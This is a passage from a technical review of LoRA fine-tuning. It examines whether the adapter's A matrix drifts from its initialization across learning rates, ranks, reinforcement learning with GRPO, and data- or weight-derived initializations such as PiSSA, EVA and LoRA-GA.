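Both groups used the same learning rate whether or not A was frozen, which may exaggerate the harm from freezing. When A trains as well, the adapter's output changes more at each step, so a frozen-A adapter may need a higher rate to learn as quickly. The T5 results fit this explanation. Freezing lowered scores by 14 points on CoLA, 12 on COPA and CB, 9 on RTE and 5 on MRPC, all small datasets that presumably gave short runs. On the much larger MNLI, QNLI and SST-2, it lowered them by only 0.3 to 1.3 points. If the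 losses came from a permanent limit on what the adapter can express, they should not disappear when there is more data to fit. WiC is an exception, since it is also small but freezing lowered its score by only 0.4 points.

*SEQR* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2025) tuned the learning rate separately for frozen and trained A and found almost no difference in performance. The experiments trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on ten tasks, with 1,000 examples per task and three seeds. A single frozen random A shared by all ten tasks averaged 87.3%, almost the same as a separately trained A for each task. The largest loss was 2 points, on the sentence-completion task HellaSwag. Six of the ten tasks, including CoLA, MRPC and RTE, also appear in the T5 experiments. The results show that freezing A need not hurt performance in short runs on small datasets, but they don't prove that the learning rate caused the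 T5 losses, because the model and the initial size of A also differed.

CARE-LoRA's update to A also hints at what A has to learn. The reconstructed gradient for A has the form KAΣ, where Σ is computed from the current batch (up to a constant factor) and K is an r × r matrix that depends on the output gradients. Each row of this gradient is therefore a mixture of the rows of AΣ, which are A's current rows reweighted towards the inputs' strongest directions. Within a batch, the output gradients affect only how these rows are mixed, through the 64 entries of K at rank 8. Ordinary LoRA can move A's rows towards any combination of training inputs, but on T5-Base it scored no better overall than CARE-LoRA. Training A may therefore have helped on these tasks mainly by fitting it better to the common input directions. This evidence is indirect, because the mixtures vary from batch to batch and task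 information can accumulate over many steps.

### Not needed and not learned

In a frozen-A run, a new B adjusts to a random A from the start. If the result is as accurate as ordinary LoRA, a good solution with a random A exists for that task, model and rank. Ordinary training may still have found a different solution, in which A changed and B came to depend on that change.

In the earlier example, where the inputs span only sixteen dimensions, freezing A doesn't reduce accuracy once B has finished training. But when both factors train, A's rows still move along the training inputs, so the trained A contains something learned that doesn't show up in a comparison of accuracies.

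Fleshman and Van Durme trained two sets of adapters, with nearly the same accuracy, and measured the average length of BAx, the adapter's contribution to a layer's output. When each adapter had its own trained A, the average lengths were similar across adapters and helped identify which dataset an input came from, even without rescaling. When the adapters shared a frozen A, the lengths varied so much between adapters that the one trained on DBpedia, a topic-classification dataset, gave the largest average whatever the input. These lengths became useful for identifying datasets only after rescaling for each adapter. The two sets also differed in learning rate and in whether their adapters shared an A, so the difference in lengths can't be attributed to training A alone.

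A drop in performance from freezing A is also hard to interpret. On TerraIncognita, training A helped a great deal, but its rows may have turned towards directions that are strong in all of the photographs rather than towards features of particular animals. The benefit shows that A learned something useful, but not that it became input-selective.

A more direct test of a trained adapter is to replace A with its initial value A₀ and keep the trained B. If accuracy falls, B relies on the changes training made to A, even if a separate run with A frozen would have reached the same score.

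## Long training, high rank and reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence that A stays close to its initial value comes from supervised runs with ranks of 8 or 16 and either a few hundred steps or a low learning rate. For reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues directly tracked A's row space during training at four learning rates. For long supervised runs, mostly indirect evidence suggests that A changes a lot at the learning rates that work best. The rank sweeps discussed here include accuracy results at high ranks, but none measured how far A moved.

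### Learning rates and run lengths

In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B at rank 8 and chose every learning rate from a sweep. With Adam, the best rate was 5e-4 for mathematics and code, and 2e-4 for general instructions. The mathematics run used 100,000 examples in batches of 32, or about 3,125 steps. At 5e-4, about 18 full steps in the same direction would move an entry of A by its initial standard deviation. Allowing for the learning rate's decay, the cosine between the final A and A₀ would be about 0.47 if the steps had random signs, and about 0.01 if they all had the same sign. For Ban and Ji's run of about 140 steps, the estimate with random signs was 0.94.

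These estimates assume full-sized steps. Adam takes smaller steps when gradients shrink relative to their recent average, and an entry whose gradient keeps reversing moves less than a random walk would. Even so, A probably did not stay close to A₀ in this run.

In *LoRA Training Dynamics*, Goel reaches a similar conclusion by another route, inferring that A must turn towards the gradient early in training. Goel starts from Thinking Machines' finding in *LoRA Without Regret* that LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning, whatever the model's width. This is hard to explain if A stays random. Under plain gradient descent, a random read vector captures only about 1/d of the gradient's squared size in a layer with d inputs, so a rank-1 adapter would need a learning rate about d times larger to make the same progress. Adam doesn't remove the problem. In the running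 example, a first step of full fine-tuning changes the output for a single input about 220 times as much as a step on B does, and that ratio doubles when the width doubles.

The argument is suggestive, but the ratio between the two best rates is not always ten. In the sweeps by Qu and colleagues, it ranged from 5 to 100, depending on the model and task.

The main evidence on the other side is the output split by Liao and Yu, which found that A₀ contributed more to the adapter's output than the displacement did. They measured each part's mean squared size after three epochs on 10,000 mathematics examples, as a percentage of the total:

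| Model | Part from A₀ | Part from the displacement | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 117.2 | 4.9 | −22.1 |
| Llama 3-8B | 117.4 | 8.1 | −25.5 |

The interaction is negative because the learned change in A cancelled some of the response from A₀. Under a constant gradient, the two parts would reinforce each other, so this cancellation is not simply the early growth of A continuing for longer.

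This result may not extend to higher learning rates. Liao and Yu normally trained A at 1e-5, and their initial entries were √3 times the usual size. If they kept those settings here, about 1,875 steps could move an entry in Llama 3-8B by 3% of its initial standard deviation if the updates had random signs, or 120% if they all had the same sign. Squared sizes also exaggerate the difference between the two parts. The root-mean-square size of the displacement's part was already a fifth to a quarter of that of the part from A₀. According to their scaling analysis, this ratio grows in proportion to A's learning rate times the number of steps, provided that successive updates don't cancel. For the same number of steps, the two parts would then be equal at a rate of 4e-5 to 5e-5, well below the rates that Qu and colleagues selected.

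In a separate sweep with one shared learning rate for A and B, 1e-5 was also far from the best setting. Average accuracy on mathematics was 34.7% at 1e-5, 48.3% at 1e-4 and 62.2% at 1e-3, then collapsed to 2.4% at 8e-3. The size of A₀ mattered less at the best rate. Accuracy varied across the three sizes tested (the standard size, one eight times larger and the much smaller size the paper proposes) by 11 points at 1e-4 and by 2 points at 1e-3.

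More steps don't necessarily remove A₀'s influence if A's learning rate stays low. In a deliberately extreme test, Liao and Yu trained Llama 3-8B with a learning rate of 1e-5 for A and 4,000 times that for B. Across runs of one, three, six and ten epochs, accuracy was 55% to 57% with their standard initialization and 75% to 78% with the smaller one. Ten epochs is about 6,250 steps, longer than most runs in the similarity studies. These were single runs and measured accuracy rather than drift, but they are good evidence that A₀'s influence doesn't simply fade with time.

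Weight decay doesn't erase A₀, the initial value of A, at ordinary settings either. At each step, the AdamW optimiser shrinks A by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay constant. With a learning rate of 1e-4 and a decay constant of 0.01, halving A₀ takes about 690,000 steps. The method of Wu and colleagues works faster because it applies a separate shrinkage factor that doesn't depend on the learning rate.

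Some evidence also suggests that the directions A acquires are useful. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth froze a new A on the final input directions of an ordinary rank-2 adapter trained on the JSON task, then retrained B. Accuracy was 3.85 points higher than with A frozen on singular directions of the pretrained weights. Directions from the first gradient recovered only 0.96 points of that gain, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests that at least some of the useful directions emerged after the first training step. However, one of the experiment's control checks failed, and accuracy on OpenBookQA did not detectably rise with A's overlap with the learned directions.

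### The singular values of trained matrices

Qu and colleagues also measured the stable rank of A and B during their Llama-2-7B runs. The stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It equals r when all r singular values are equal and approaches 1 when one dominates.

An untrained A has a predictable value. For a Gaussian matrix with r rows, d columns and entries of standard deviation σ, the squared singular values add up to about rdσ², and the largest singular value is about σ(√d + √r). The stable rank is therefore about

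r / (1 + √(r/d))²

At rank 8 with 4,096 inputs, this gives 7.3. The table compares that figure with the values after training and also includes the entropy of the squared singular values, scaled so that 1 means they are all equal.

| Matrices, rank 8 | Stable rank | Scaled entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained A (calculated) | about 7.3 | above 0.99 |
| A and B trained with Adam | about 3–5 | about 0.80–0.95 |
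| A and B trained with Muon | about 6–7 | about 0.98–1.0 |

The ranges that Qu and colleagues quote cover A and B together, so A's value under Adam could be near 5, the top of the range. That is still well below 7.3, so these A matrices probably changed. We can't make the same comparison for B because it has no singular values to compare with before training.

The stable rank of A can fall without A moving far. If training adds a single new direction, perpendicular to the rows of A₀, a displacement 31% as large as A₀ lowers the stable rank to about 5, and one 56% as large lowers it to about 3. The cosine similarity between the trained matrix and A₀ would still be 0.96 in the first case and 0.87 in the second. Both sets of findings can therefore be true, because A can look almost unchanged as a whole while one learned direction dominates its response.

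The entropies suggest that at least some matrices changed by more than this minimum, since one new direction of those sizes would give values between 0.93 and 0.99. But a concentrated A isn't necessarily input-selective, because the inputs' strongest common directions could produce the same concentration on almost any task.

The stable rank is much less informative for the Muon optimiser, which makes all the singular values of each update nearly equal and so strengthens many directions at once. A could therefore move far from A₀ while its stable rank stayed near 7. A value close to the null baseline is only weak evidence that A has not changed, though a value far below it is good evidence of change.

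### High rank

When r equals d_in, A is a square matrix, and a random square matrix is almost always invertible. With α/r set to 1, choosing B = ΔW·A⁻¹ then reproduces any update ΔW exactly. Freezing A at full rank therefore does not limit what the adapter can express, although it can still slow training.

With equal-variance inputs, the share of the target that a frozen random A captures rises gradually with rank, from 0.4% at rank 16 to 12.5% at rank 512 in the running example. The share rises faster when the inputs are redundant. In the earlier case with most of the variance in 256 directions, and a target that depends equally on all directions, it is 4.7% at rank 16, 18% at rank 64 and 35% at rank 128.

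If frozen and trained A perform equally well at high rank, we can infer little about what a trained A contains, because near full rank the algebra implies equal performance even if training changes A substantially. Row spaces also become less useful for detecting the change as rank rises. Two unrelated row spaces have an overlap of 0.125 at rank 512, and at full rank every invertible A has the same row space. Anything A learned would then show up only in how strongly it responds to each direction.

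Freezing B has the same limit, since a square random B is also invertible. The gap between freezing A and freezing B should therefore shrink as rank rises, and it did in the OpenBookQA experiments of Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth. Freezing A led by about 7 points at rank 8, 3 points at rank 16, 1.4 to 1.9 points at rank 32 and 1.2 points at rank 64, averaged over their two sets of singular directions. At rank 256, there was no detectable difference on either main task between PiCa, which freezes A, and an adapter that freezes B.

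Invertibility can't fully explain why the gap closes. The gap had mostly closed by rank 64, which is only 4% of the 1,536 inputs to most of this model's layers, so A was still far from square. More likely, these tasks need few directions, and a moderate rank supplies enough of them whether A or B is frozen.

Qu and colleagues ran the broadest rank sweep, training both factors at ranks from 2 to 512 and choosing the learning rate separately at each rank. In the mathematics runs with Adam, accuracy kept improving at high ranks, while the best learning rate fell by a factor of 14. The table gives that rate and, for layers with 4,096 inputs, two original estimates of how it affects A.

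| Rank | Best learning rate | Same-direction steps to move by one initial standard deviation | Cosine with A₀ after the run, random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1e-3 | 9 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 5e-4 | 18 | 0.47 |
| 32 | 3e-4 | 30 | 0.66 |
| 128 | 1e-4 | 90 | 0.94 |
| 512 | 7e-5 | 129 | 0.97 |

The best learning rate probably fell because Qu and colleagues set α to twice the rank. This keeps the scale α/r at 2, so each extra row-column pair adds to the update at full scale. Goel argues that the best rate under Adam stays constant if α is fixed instead, because the update then averages over the r pairs.

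High rank and a high learning rate therefore tend to have opposing effects on A. If the steps had random signs, a rank-512 A would stay much closer to its initialization than a rank-8 A trained on the same data. If the signs agreed consistently, training would almost erase the initialization at every rank in the table. The sweep reports accuracy, so it can't show which happened. It also doesn't show what training A contributed, because both A and B were trained throughout.

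### Drift under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, with a reward for good ones. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common version, samples several answers to the same question and weights each by its reward minus the group's mean reward. For example, suppose correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. If six of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.75, so each correct answer gets a weight of 0.25 and each wrong one gets −0.75.

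Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. They trained eight models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of two Llama and two Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They put rank-16 adapters on all linear layers in the transformer blocks and trained them with Adam at a learning rate of 5e-6, 5e-5, 5e-4 or 5e-3.

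One experiment measured how much the update at step 5 overlapped with the update at later steps, separately for its input directions, which track A's row space, and its output directions, which track B's column space. With the standard initialization, where A is random and B is zero, the overlap generally fell further on the output side, so B's column space rotated more than A's row space. When A started at zero and B at random, A's row space rotated more.

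The reversal is strong evidence that the difference in rotation depends mostly on which matrix starts at zero. It appeared on both datasets, and in both supervised training and reinforcement learning. It would be hard to explain if A rotated little simply because it is applied to the input.

Comparing with step 5 contributes to the pattern because, as in Ban and Ji's comparison, a matrix that started at zero has learned very little by then. For a random A, step 5 is a reasonable substitute for the true start at most of these rates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the entries could have moved by at most about 20% of their initial standard deviation at 5e-4, and by much less at the two lower rates. At 5e-3 they could already have moved by twice that standard deviation, so a high overlap with step 5 would not show that A was close to A₀.

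One strong new direction also lowers this overlap by at most 1/16, so A's row space could look stable in these runs even if a learned direction dominates A's response.

Liu and colleagues report that GRPO rotated the update markedly faster than supervised training at small learning rates, and that the gap narrowed as the learning rate increased. The difference was on the output side, in B, with the standard initialization, and on the input side when A was initialized to zero. The faster rotation under GRPO is therefore not evidence that A moves away from its random initialization sooner in an ordinary LoRA run.

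### Subtracting the group's mean reward

To find out why GRPO differs from supervised training, Liu and colleagues changed one part of the procedure at a time:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions.
2. Training only on correct answers that the model had generated beforehand.
3. The same stored answers, with each weighted by its reward minus the group's mean.
4. GRPO, which samples new answers during training and adds its own limits on each update.

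The first two behaved alike, and so did the last two. The behavior changed with the subtraction of the mean, not with the switch to the model's own answers or to fresh samples. Subtracting the mean removes what the answers in a group have in common, and it also gives negative weights to wrong answers, which previously had no weight. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

Liu and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model in which each group is a pair of inputs. Some features are similar within a pair (correlation ρₐ), while newly useful features contrast (a negative correlation ρₒ). Subtracting the pair's mean leaves (1 − ρₐ²)/2 of the squared error from the shared features and (1 − ρₐρₒ)/2 of the error from products of shared and new features. With ρₐ = 0.8 and ρₒ = −0.5, that is 0.18 and 0.70. The shared part would otherwise keep successive updates pointing in similar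 directions. With most of it removed, differences between batches have more influence and the directions rotate faster.

A theorem for plain stochastic gradient descent shows faster rotation for the column space of B. In the model it covers, however, the input passes through B before A, the opposite of the order in a LoRA layer. The theorem therefore supports the general mechanism but doesn't predict how A's row space behaves in a language model trained with Adam.

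The subtraction also affected how evenly the update used its sixteen directions. Under GRPO, the update became more concentrated in a few directions at every learning rate. Under supervised training at 5e-5 and 5e-4, it began to spread out after about 25 steps. B alone can produce concentration by weighting some combinations of A's outputs more than others, so concentration doesn't show that A has changed.

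### Learning rates that work for reinforcement learning

The learning rates at which GRPO succeeds may matter more for A than the algorithm itself does. The table gives GSM8K test accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B from Liu and colleagues' runs of at most 1,000 steps. The last two columns are this report's own estimates for a full 1,000 steps with their linearly decaying learning rate.

| Learning rate | Supervised accuracy | GRPO accuracy | Cosine with A₀, random signs | Cosine with A₀, all signs agree |
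|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5e-6 | 32.4% | 27.0% | above 0.999 | 0.97 |
| 5e-5 | 43.0% | 42.4% | 0.996 | 0.38 |
| 5e-4 | 42.7% | 0.2% | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| 5e-3 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.11 | below 0.01 |

Supervised training worked about equally well at learning rates of 5e-5 and 5e-4, and at the higher rate A would lose a good part of its initial direction even if its updates had random signs. GRPO failed completely at 5e-4. At 5e-5, A could turn away from its initial direction only if its gradients were fairly consistent. Subtracting the group mean probably makes such consistency less likely, because it removes much of what successive updates have in common. A trained with GRPO may therefore stay close to A₀ mainly because the learning rate has to be small.

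Liu and colleagues used their findings to modify the optimiser for GRPO. They changed only B's updates, strengthening the weaker new output directions relative to the stronger ones. This gave the highest accuracy in six of eight combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, it raised accuracy from 42.4% to 47.7%, although the standard errors over three seeds were 3.3 and 1.9 points. On MATH, the same model's accuracy fell from 9.4% to 8.2%. They did not test a matching change to A, so the results don't show whether faster rotation on the input side would also help.

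## Starting A from data or from pretrained weights

To speed up training or improve accuracy, many newer methods replace LoRA's random A₀ with one computed from the pretrained weights, the layer's inputs or the gradient of the loss. A then has recognisable structure before the first training step, so structure in the trained A is even weaker evidence of learning than it is after a random start.

### Pretrained weights

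The singular value decomposition writes W₀ as USVᵀ, with output directions in the columns of U, input directions in the columns of V and the singular values on the diagonal of S, from largest to smallest. PiSSA (2024) starts both matrices from the r largest:

A₀ = S_r^(1/2) V_rᵀ, B₀ = U_r S_r^(1/2)

In PiSSA, each row of A₀ is one of the input directions to which the pretrained layer responds most strongly, multiplied by the square root of its singular value. The adapter therefore starts with the strongest part of the pretrained layer. PiSSA subtracts B₀A₀ from the frozen weights to leave the model unchanged at step 0, so the layer uses W₀ − B₀A₀ + BA.

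MiLoRA (2025) applies the same formulas to the r smallest singular values, so that training leaves the strongest directions alone. OLoRA (2024) starts the adapter from a QR decomposition, which factors a matrix into Q, with perpendicular unit columns, and an upper-triangular R. It uses the first r columns of Q and the first r rows of R. In the notation of He and colleagues, which puts the input dimension first, A gets the columns of Q. Because QR takes a matrix's columns in stored order, A₀ spans the weight vectors of the layer's first r outputs, however weak they are.

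### Layer inputs

EVA, the method of Paischer, Hauzenberger and colleagues, in *Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning via Explained Variance Adaptation*, takes A₀ from the data:

A₀ = the top r eigenvectors of Σ, as rows; B₀ = 0

EVA runs batches of training text through the frozen model, collects the inputs to each layer and updates an estimate of their main directions after each batch. It stops when the directions stop changing. It also moves rank between layers, so some adapters end up with more rows than others.

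Yin and colleagues compute the same directions by incremental principal component analysis, using 10% of the training data in their language experiments. They chose these directions because no other r-dimensional projection lets a linear decoder reconstruct the inputs with less squared error. Paischer and colleagues' reason is that an A₀ built from these directions maximises the expected squared size of B's first gradient among all A₀ with perpendicular unit rows, provided that the output gradient doesn't depend on the input.

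CorDA (2024) initialises the adapter using both the pretrained weights W₀ and the covariance Σ of the layer's inputs. It decomposes W₀Σ as USVᵀ, then multiplies by Σ⁻¹ on the right to recover W₀, so the rows of A₀ are multiples of the rows of V_rᵀΣ⁻¹. It either computes Σ on question-answering data and takes the smallest components, to protect existing knowledge, or computes Σ on training data and takes the largest, to favour the new task.

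### Gradients

LoRA-GA (2024) computes the gradient G of the full weight matrix on a sample of training data and decomposes it. It initializes A₀ with the top r input directions of G and B₀ with output directions r+1 to 2r. Because the two matrices use different directions, the first LoRA step can be a rank-2r approximation of a full fine-tuning step, instead of a rank-r one.

LoRA-One (2025) uses the top r directions on both sides. With −G = USVᵀ, and the singular values divided by the largest of them, it sets

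A₀ = S_r^(1/2) V_rᵀ/√γ, B₀ = U_r S_r^(1/2)/√γ

where γ is a constant that controls the size. B₀A₀ then points along a step of full fine-tuning, so LoRA-One leaves it in the model instead of subtracting it. GoRA, by contrast, keeps A₀ random and uses the gradient only to choose B₀.

A small example shows how differently these methods choose. Take a layer with three inputs, three outputs and an adapter of rank 1. W₀ is diagonal with entries 4, 2 and 1, and Σ is diagonal with entries 1, 9 and 1. The task requires output 1 to rise by the value of input 3, and the loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is −ΔΣ, where Δ is the required change. With γ = 1, the methods start as follows:

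| Method | A₀ | B₀ (as a row) |
|---|---|---|
| PiSSA | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| MiLoRA | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| EVA, Yin and colleagues | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| CorDA, largest component | (0, 0.47, 0) | (0, 4.24, 0) |
| LoRA-One | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |

MiLoRA and LoRA-One start from the same A₀ for unrelated reasons. MiLoRA picks input 3 because the pretrained layer responds to it least, while LoRA-One picks it because the task depends on it.

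The gradient reflects the variance of the inputs as well as the task. Suppose output 2 must also rise by 0.2 times input 2. That requirement is five times smaller than the one for input 3, but input 2 has nine times the variance, so its entry in −G is 1.8, against 1 for input 3. LoRA-One's A₀ therefore switches to (0, 1, 0), the direction EVA would have chosen without any information about the task.

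### Reported gains

Yin and colleagues report average gains over random projections of 1.5 points on commonsense reasoning and 2.3 points on VTAB-1k, a set of 19 image tasks. They also report that their method matches ordinary LoRA with about half the trainable parameters when A stays frozen. The separate results are less uniform:

| Model and tasks | Ordinary LoRA, A trained | A from inputs, trained | A from inputs, frozen |
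|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, commonsense | 77.6 | 81.1 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3 8B, commonsense | 85.5 | 85.9 | 85.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, commonsense | 86.3 | 87.7 | 87.6 |
| Gemma-3 4B, commonsense | 83.1 | 83.6 | 82.0 |
| SigLIP-2, VTAB-1k | 74.7 | 76.5 | 73.7 |

More than half of the total commonsense gain over trained LoRA comes from Llama-2, the oldest model. Freezing the computed A matches or beats ordinary LoRA on three of the four language models, but scores about a point lower on Gemma-3 and on the image tasks. It beats a frozen random A in every row, by 0.6 to 6.2 points.

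Paischer and colleagues searched over learning rates and ranks on GLUE. With RoBERTa-large, EVA averaged 89.6, ordinary LoRA and OLoRA 89.3, LoRA-GA 89.1, PiSSA 88.9 and CorDA 87.9. With the smaller DeBERTa-v3-base, EVA also led ordinary LoRA by 0.3 points. These leads are weak evidence that EVA is better, because scores on the smaller tasks often varied by about a point between seeds. On both models, three of the five computed starts did worse than ordinary LoRA's random start.

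The broadest comparison gives even less support for computing A₀ from data or pretrained weights. He and colleagues tested 20 LoRA variants on Llama-3.1-8B at eight learning rates from 1e-6 to 1e-3. On GSM8K, ordinary LoRA reached 75.51% at its best learning rate. The best variant, LoRA+, reached 75.59%, which is one more correct answer on a test of 1,319 questions, and it changes learning rates rather than A₀. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, only two variants beat ordinary LoRA, both by a small margin, and both change how adapters share or build up rank.

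At a learning rate of 1e-6, however, LoRA-GA scored 64.06% on GSM8K and ordinary LoRA 52.82%. He and colleagues explain that LoRA-GA's first gradients are about 100 times larger, which makes up for a learning rate that is too low. Similarly, when they raised the batch size to 256, which left fewer steps, ordinary LoRA fell from 72.71% to 65.28% while LoRA-GA's score held up. They used one seed throughout, so they could have missed a real advantage of half a point, but probably not one of several points at the best learning rate.

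### Better directions or a larger start

If a computed A₀ helps mainly when the learning rate is low, its directions may matter less than its size. Most of these methods change both, so their effects are hard to separate.

In the running example, inputs have variance 1 in 256 directions and 0.01 in the rest. The rows of EVA's A have length 1 instead of 0.577 and point along high-variance directions. Ax is therefore typically about 6.5 times as large as with the usual random A₀, so B's early updates change the output faster. But EVA adds almost no expressive power for these inputs. With A frozen, the best possible B would capture 5.4% of a target that depends equally on all input directions, compared with 4.7% for a random A.

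The answer changes if the variance of the k-th direction falls as k^(−0.8), one of the patterns discussed earlier for feed-forward layers. The same calculation then gives about 20% for the top sixteen directions and 6% for a random A. The better directions may therefore explain part of the gains Yin and colleagues found with A frozen. However, an A frozen on the top directions can't respond to a rare feature that lies outside them, because it is perpendicular to all the other directions.

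*The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) argues that size explains most of the gain from PiSSA and similar methods. Its method, LoRAM, builds both starting matrices from sine waves across the coordinates and scales them so that B₀A₀ is about as large as in PiSSA. The order of coordinates in a language model is arbitrary, so the waves contain no information about the weights or the data. On GSM8K at rank 16, Llama-2-7B scored 31.5% with ordinary LoRA, 37.7% with PiSSA and 40.3% with LoRAM. Keeping the usual random A₀ and raising the multiplier on BA from 1 to 4 gave 39.0%.

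They then built a matched version of each of the other methods, keeping the scale of its initialization but replacing the directions with sine waves. The table averages four mathematics and coding benchmarks at ranks 16 and 128. Ordinary LoRA scored 21.8 on the same average.

| Method | Its own directions | Sine waves of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA-GA | 27.4 | 23.6 |
| PiSSA | 25.0 | 24.3 |
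| CorDA | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| MiLoRA | 21.1 | 21.2 |

The sine waves keep about three quarters of PiSSA's gain over ordinary LoRA, but only a third of LoRA-GA's. At rank 16, LoRA-GA's GSM8K score fell from 45.7% to 30.9%, slightly below ordinary LoRA. Zhang, Li and colleagues count this as support for their view, because LoRA-GA's directions are the ones that make the gradient largest. But that stretches the claim, since directions matter if they determine how large the updates become. The experiment shows that replacing gradient directions with arbitrary ones of the same size can hurt performance.

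All of these runs used a learning rate of 2e-5 and lasted about 780 steps. At that rate, an entry of a standard A₀ takes about 450 steps in the same direction to change by its own initial size. A larger initialization should help most under these conditions, and the sweep by He and colleagues suggests that a higher learning rate would have closed much of the gap.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also derive an exact rule that clarifies this trade-off. Under Adam, multiplying both A₀ and A's learning rate by c has the same effect as multiplying the scale α by c, apart from rounding and similar small effects. Multiplying A₀ alone by c is therefore equivalent to leaving A₀ unchanged, multiplying α by c and dividing A's learning rate by c. So a larger A₀ makes the adapter learn faster through B, while A's rows turn more slowly.

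### Normalising the columns

*Normalized Low-Rank Adaptation* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, August 2026) keeps A₀ random but scales each of its columns, one per input coordinate, to length 1. In the first training step, the squared length of a column acts as a learning rate for its coordinate, so equal column lengths give every coordinate the same rate.

In experiments that fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics and on code, normalising A's columns once, at the start, raised the average over four benchmarks from 37.93 to 42.38. Keeping them normalised throughout training raised it to 43.37. On the two mathematics benchmarks alone, the average was 29.3 with the usual uniform start, 29.8 with the same start and normalised rows, and 37.2 with the same start and normalised columns.

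Kang and colleagues attribute the gain to the columns being both longer and equal in length, but the increase in length is by far the bigger change. Their parameter count implies rank 32, and in a layer with 3,072 inputs a random column then has a squared length within about 16% of the average, so the lengths are already fairly similar. Giving each column length 1 makes the columns 17 times longer than usual, while giving each row length 1 enlarges A₀ only 1.7 times, so comparing the two mostly compares a large increase in size with a small one.

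A start listed as uniform between −1 and 1 averaged only 29.6, which doesn't fit this explanation, because it would be larger than the normalised start. Either a start can be too large or the label is wrong. The label is in doubt because the text calls the three distributions random uniform, Gaussian and Kaiming uniform. Testing a random A₀ multiplied by 17, with its columns left unequal, would settle the matter, but the comparison doesn't include one.

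A larger A₀ isn't always better. Liao and Yu got their gains with a much smaller A₀ and a far higher learning rate for B. The size of A₀, the scale α and the two learning rates together determine how fast the output changes, so a method that improves one of them can look effective when the others are badly set.

The experiments of Kang and colleagues also show that A may need to contain little information. They compared their method with MiSS, which freezes A as a row of identity matrices, [I, I, …, I]. The first of A's r outputs is the sum of input coordinates 1, r+1, 2r+1 and so on. This A has unit columns but does not depend on the task, the data or the weights. MiSS averaged 42.70, well above ordinary LoRA and slightly above the trainable version with columns normalised at the start.

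### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Faster early learning can do harm when training is unstable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers, for instance against the known solution to a mathematics problem, and training rewards the correct ones. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* that PiSSA and MiLoRA can destabilise this kind of training.

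One proposed method starts A from singular vectors of W₀, without the singular values, and B from zero. LoRA-RLPO uses the top r input directions, A₀ = V_rᵀ, and LoRA-RLMO uses the bottom r. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Start | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 62.4 | 30.4 |
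| PiSSA | 4.6 | 24.7 |
| MiLoRA | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| LoRA-RLPO | 65.0 | 36.0 |
| LoRA-RLMO | 63.8 | 32.4 |

Kang and colleagues saw the same failure on the same 1.5B model, where PiSSA averaged 0.2, MiLoRA 18.0 and ordinary LoRA 42.8, compared with 41.0 for the untrained model. The collapse of PiSSA is well supported, at least for this model. The advantage of the new starts over ordinary LoRA is less certain, because on the 1.5B model ordinary LoRA's average had a standard deviation of 3.0 points across seeds, more than LoRA-RLPO's lead. The 7B results are stronger evidence, since both new starts also beat ordinary LoRA at each of three learning rates.

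Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the instability to the adapter's starting directions, which steer the updates, and the singular values, which enlarge them. They prove that under plain gradient descent, PiSSA's first update is at least σ_r times as large as it would be with the same starting directions but no singular values, where σ_r is the r-th largest singular value of W₀. Under Adam, which they used in the experiments, the factor should be closer to √σ_r. When they removed the singular values from both A₀ and B₀, PiSSA's collapse came later and was milder, and MiLoRA's nearly disappeared. Decaying the learning rate also helped MiLoRA, but PiSSA still collapsed late in training.

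Their case for perpendicular unit rows in particular is weaker. They bound the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning by a quantity proportional to the norm of I − A₀ᵀA₀. That norm is never below 1, and it equals 1 whenever no singular value of A₀ exceeds √2. Perpendicular unit rows meet this condition, but so do the standard uniform start, whose singular values are about 0.54 to 0.61 in the running example, and the Gaussian start they use as their baseline. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer perpendicular unit rows to either of the other starts.

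A similar problem affects an extra experiment, in which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that a start with perpendicular unit rows, built from a wavelet transform of a Gaussian matrix, beat ordinary LoRA on most benchmarks. An orthonormal transform of a Gaussian matrix is another Gaussian matrix, so their wavelet start is a random A₀ with exactly perpendicular unit rows. In a layer with 1,536 inputs, the rows of a Gaussian A₀ are already nearly perpendicular and nearly of length 1. Such a small difference seems unlikely to matter much, so the improvement may be due to chance or to a different scale in the code. The better evidence that the rows' directions matter is that LoRA-RLPO also beat the starts with perpendicular unit rows that ignore the pretrained weights, while LoRA-RLMO did about as well as those starts.

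### Structure inherited from the start

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tracked how closely A aligned with the singular vectors of W₀ during reinforcement learning. With LoRA-RLPO, A stayed closely aligned with the top input directions throughout, and with LoRA-RLMO it stayed aligned with the bottom ones. When A was initialized without using W₀, it showed low alignment with both.

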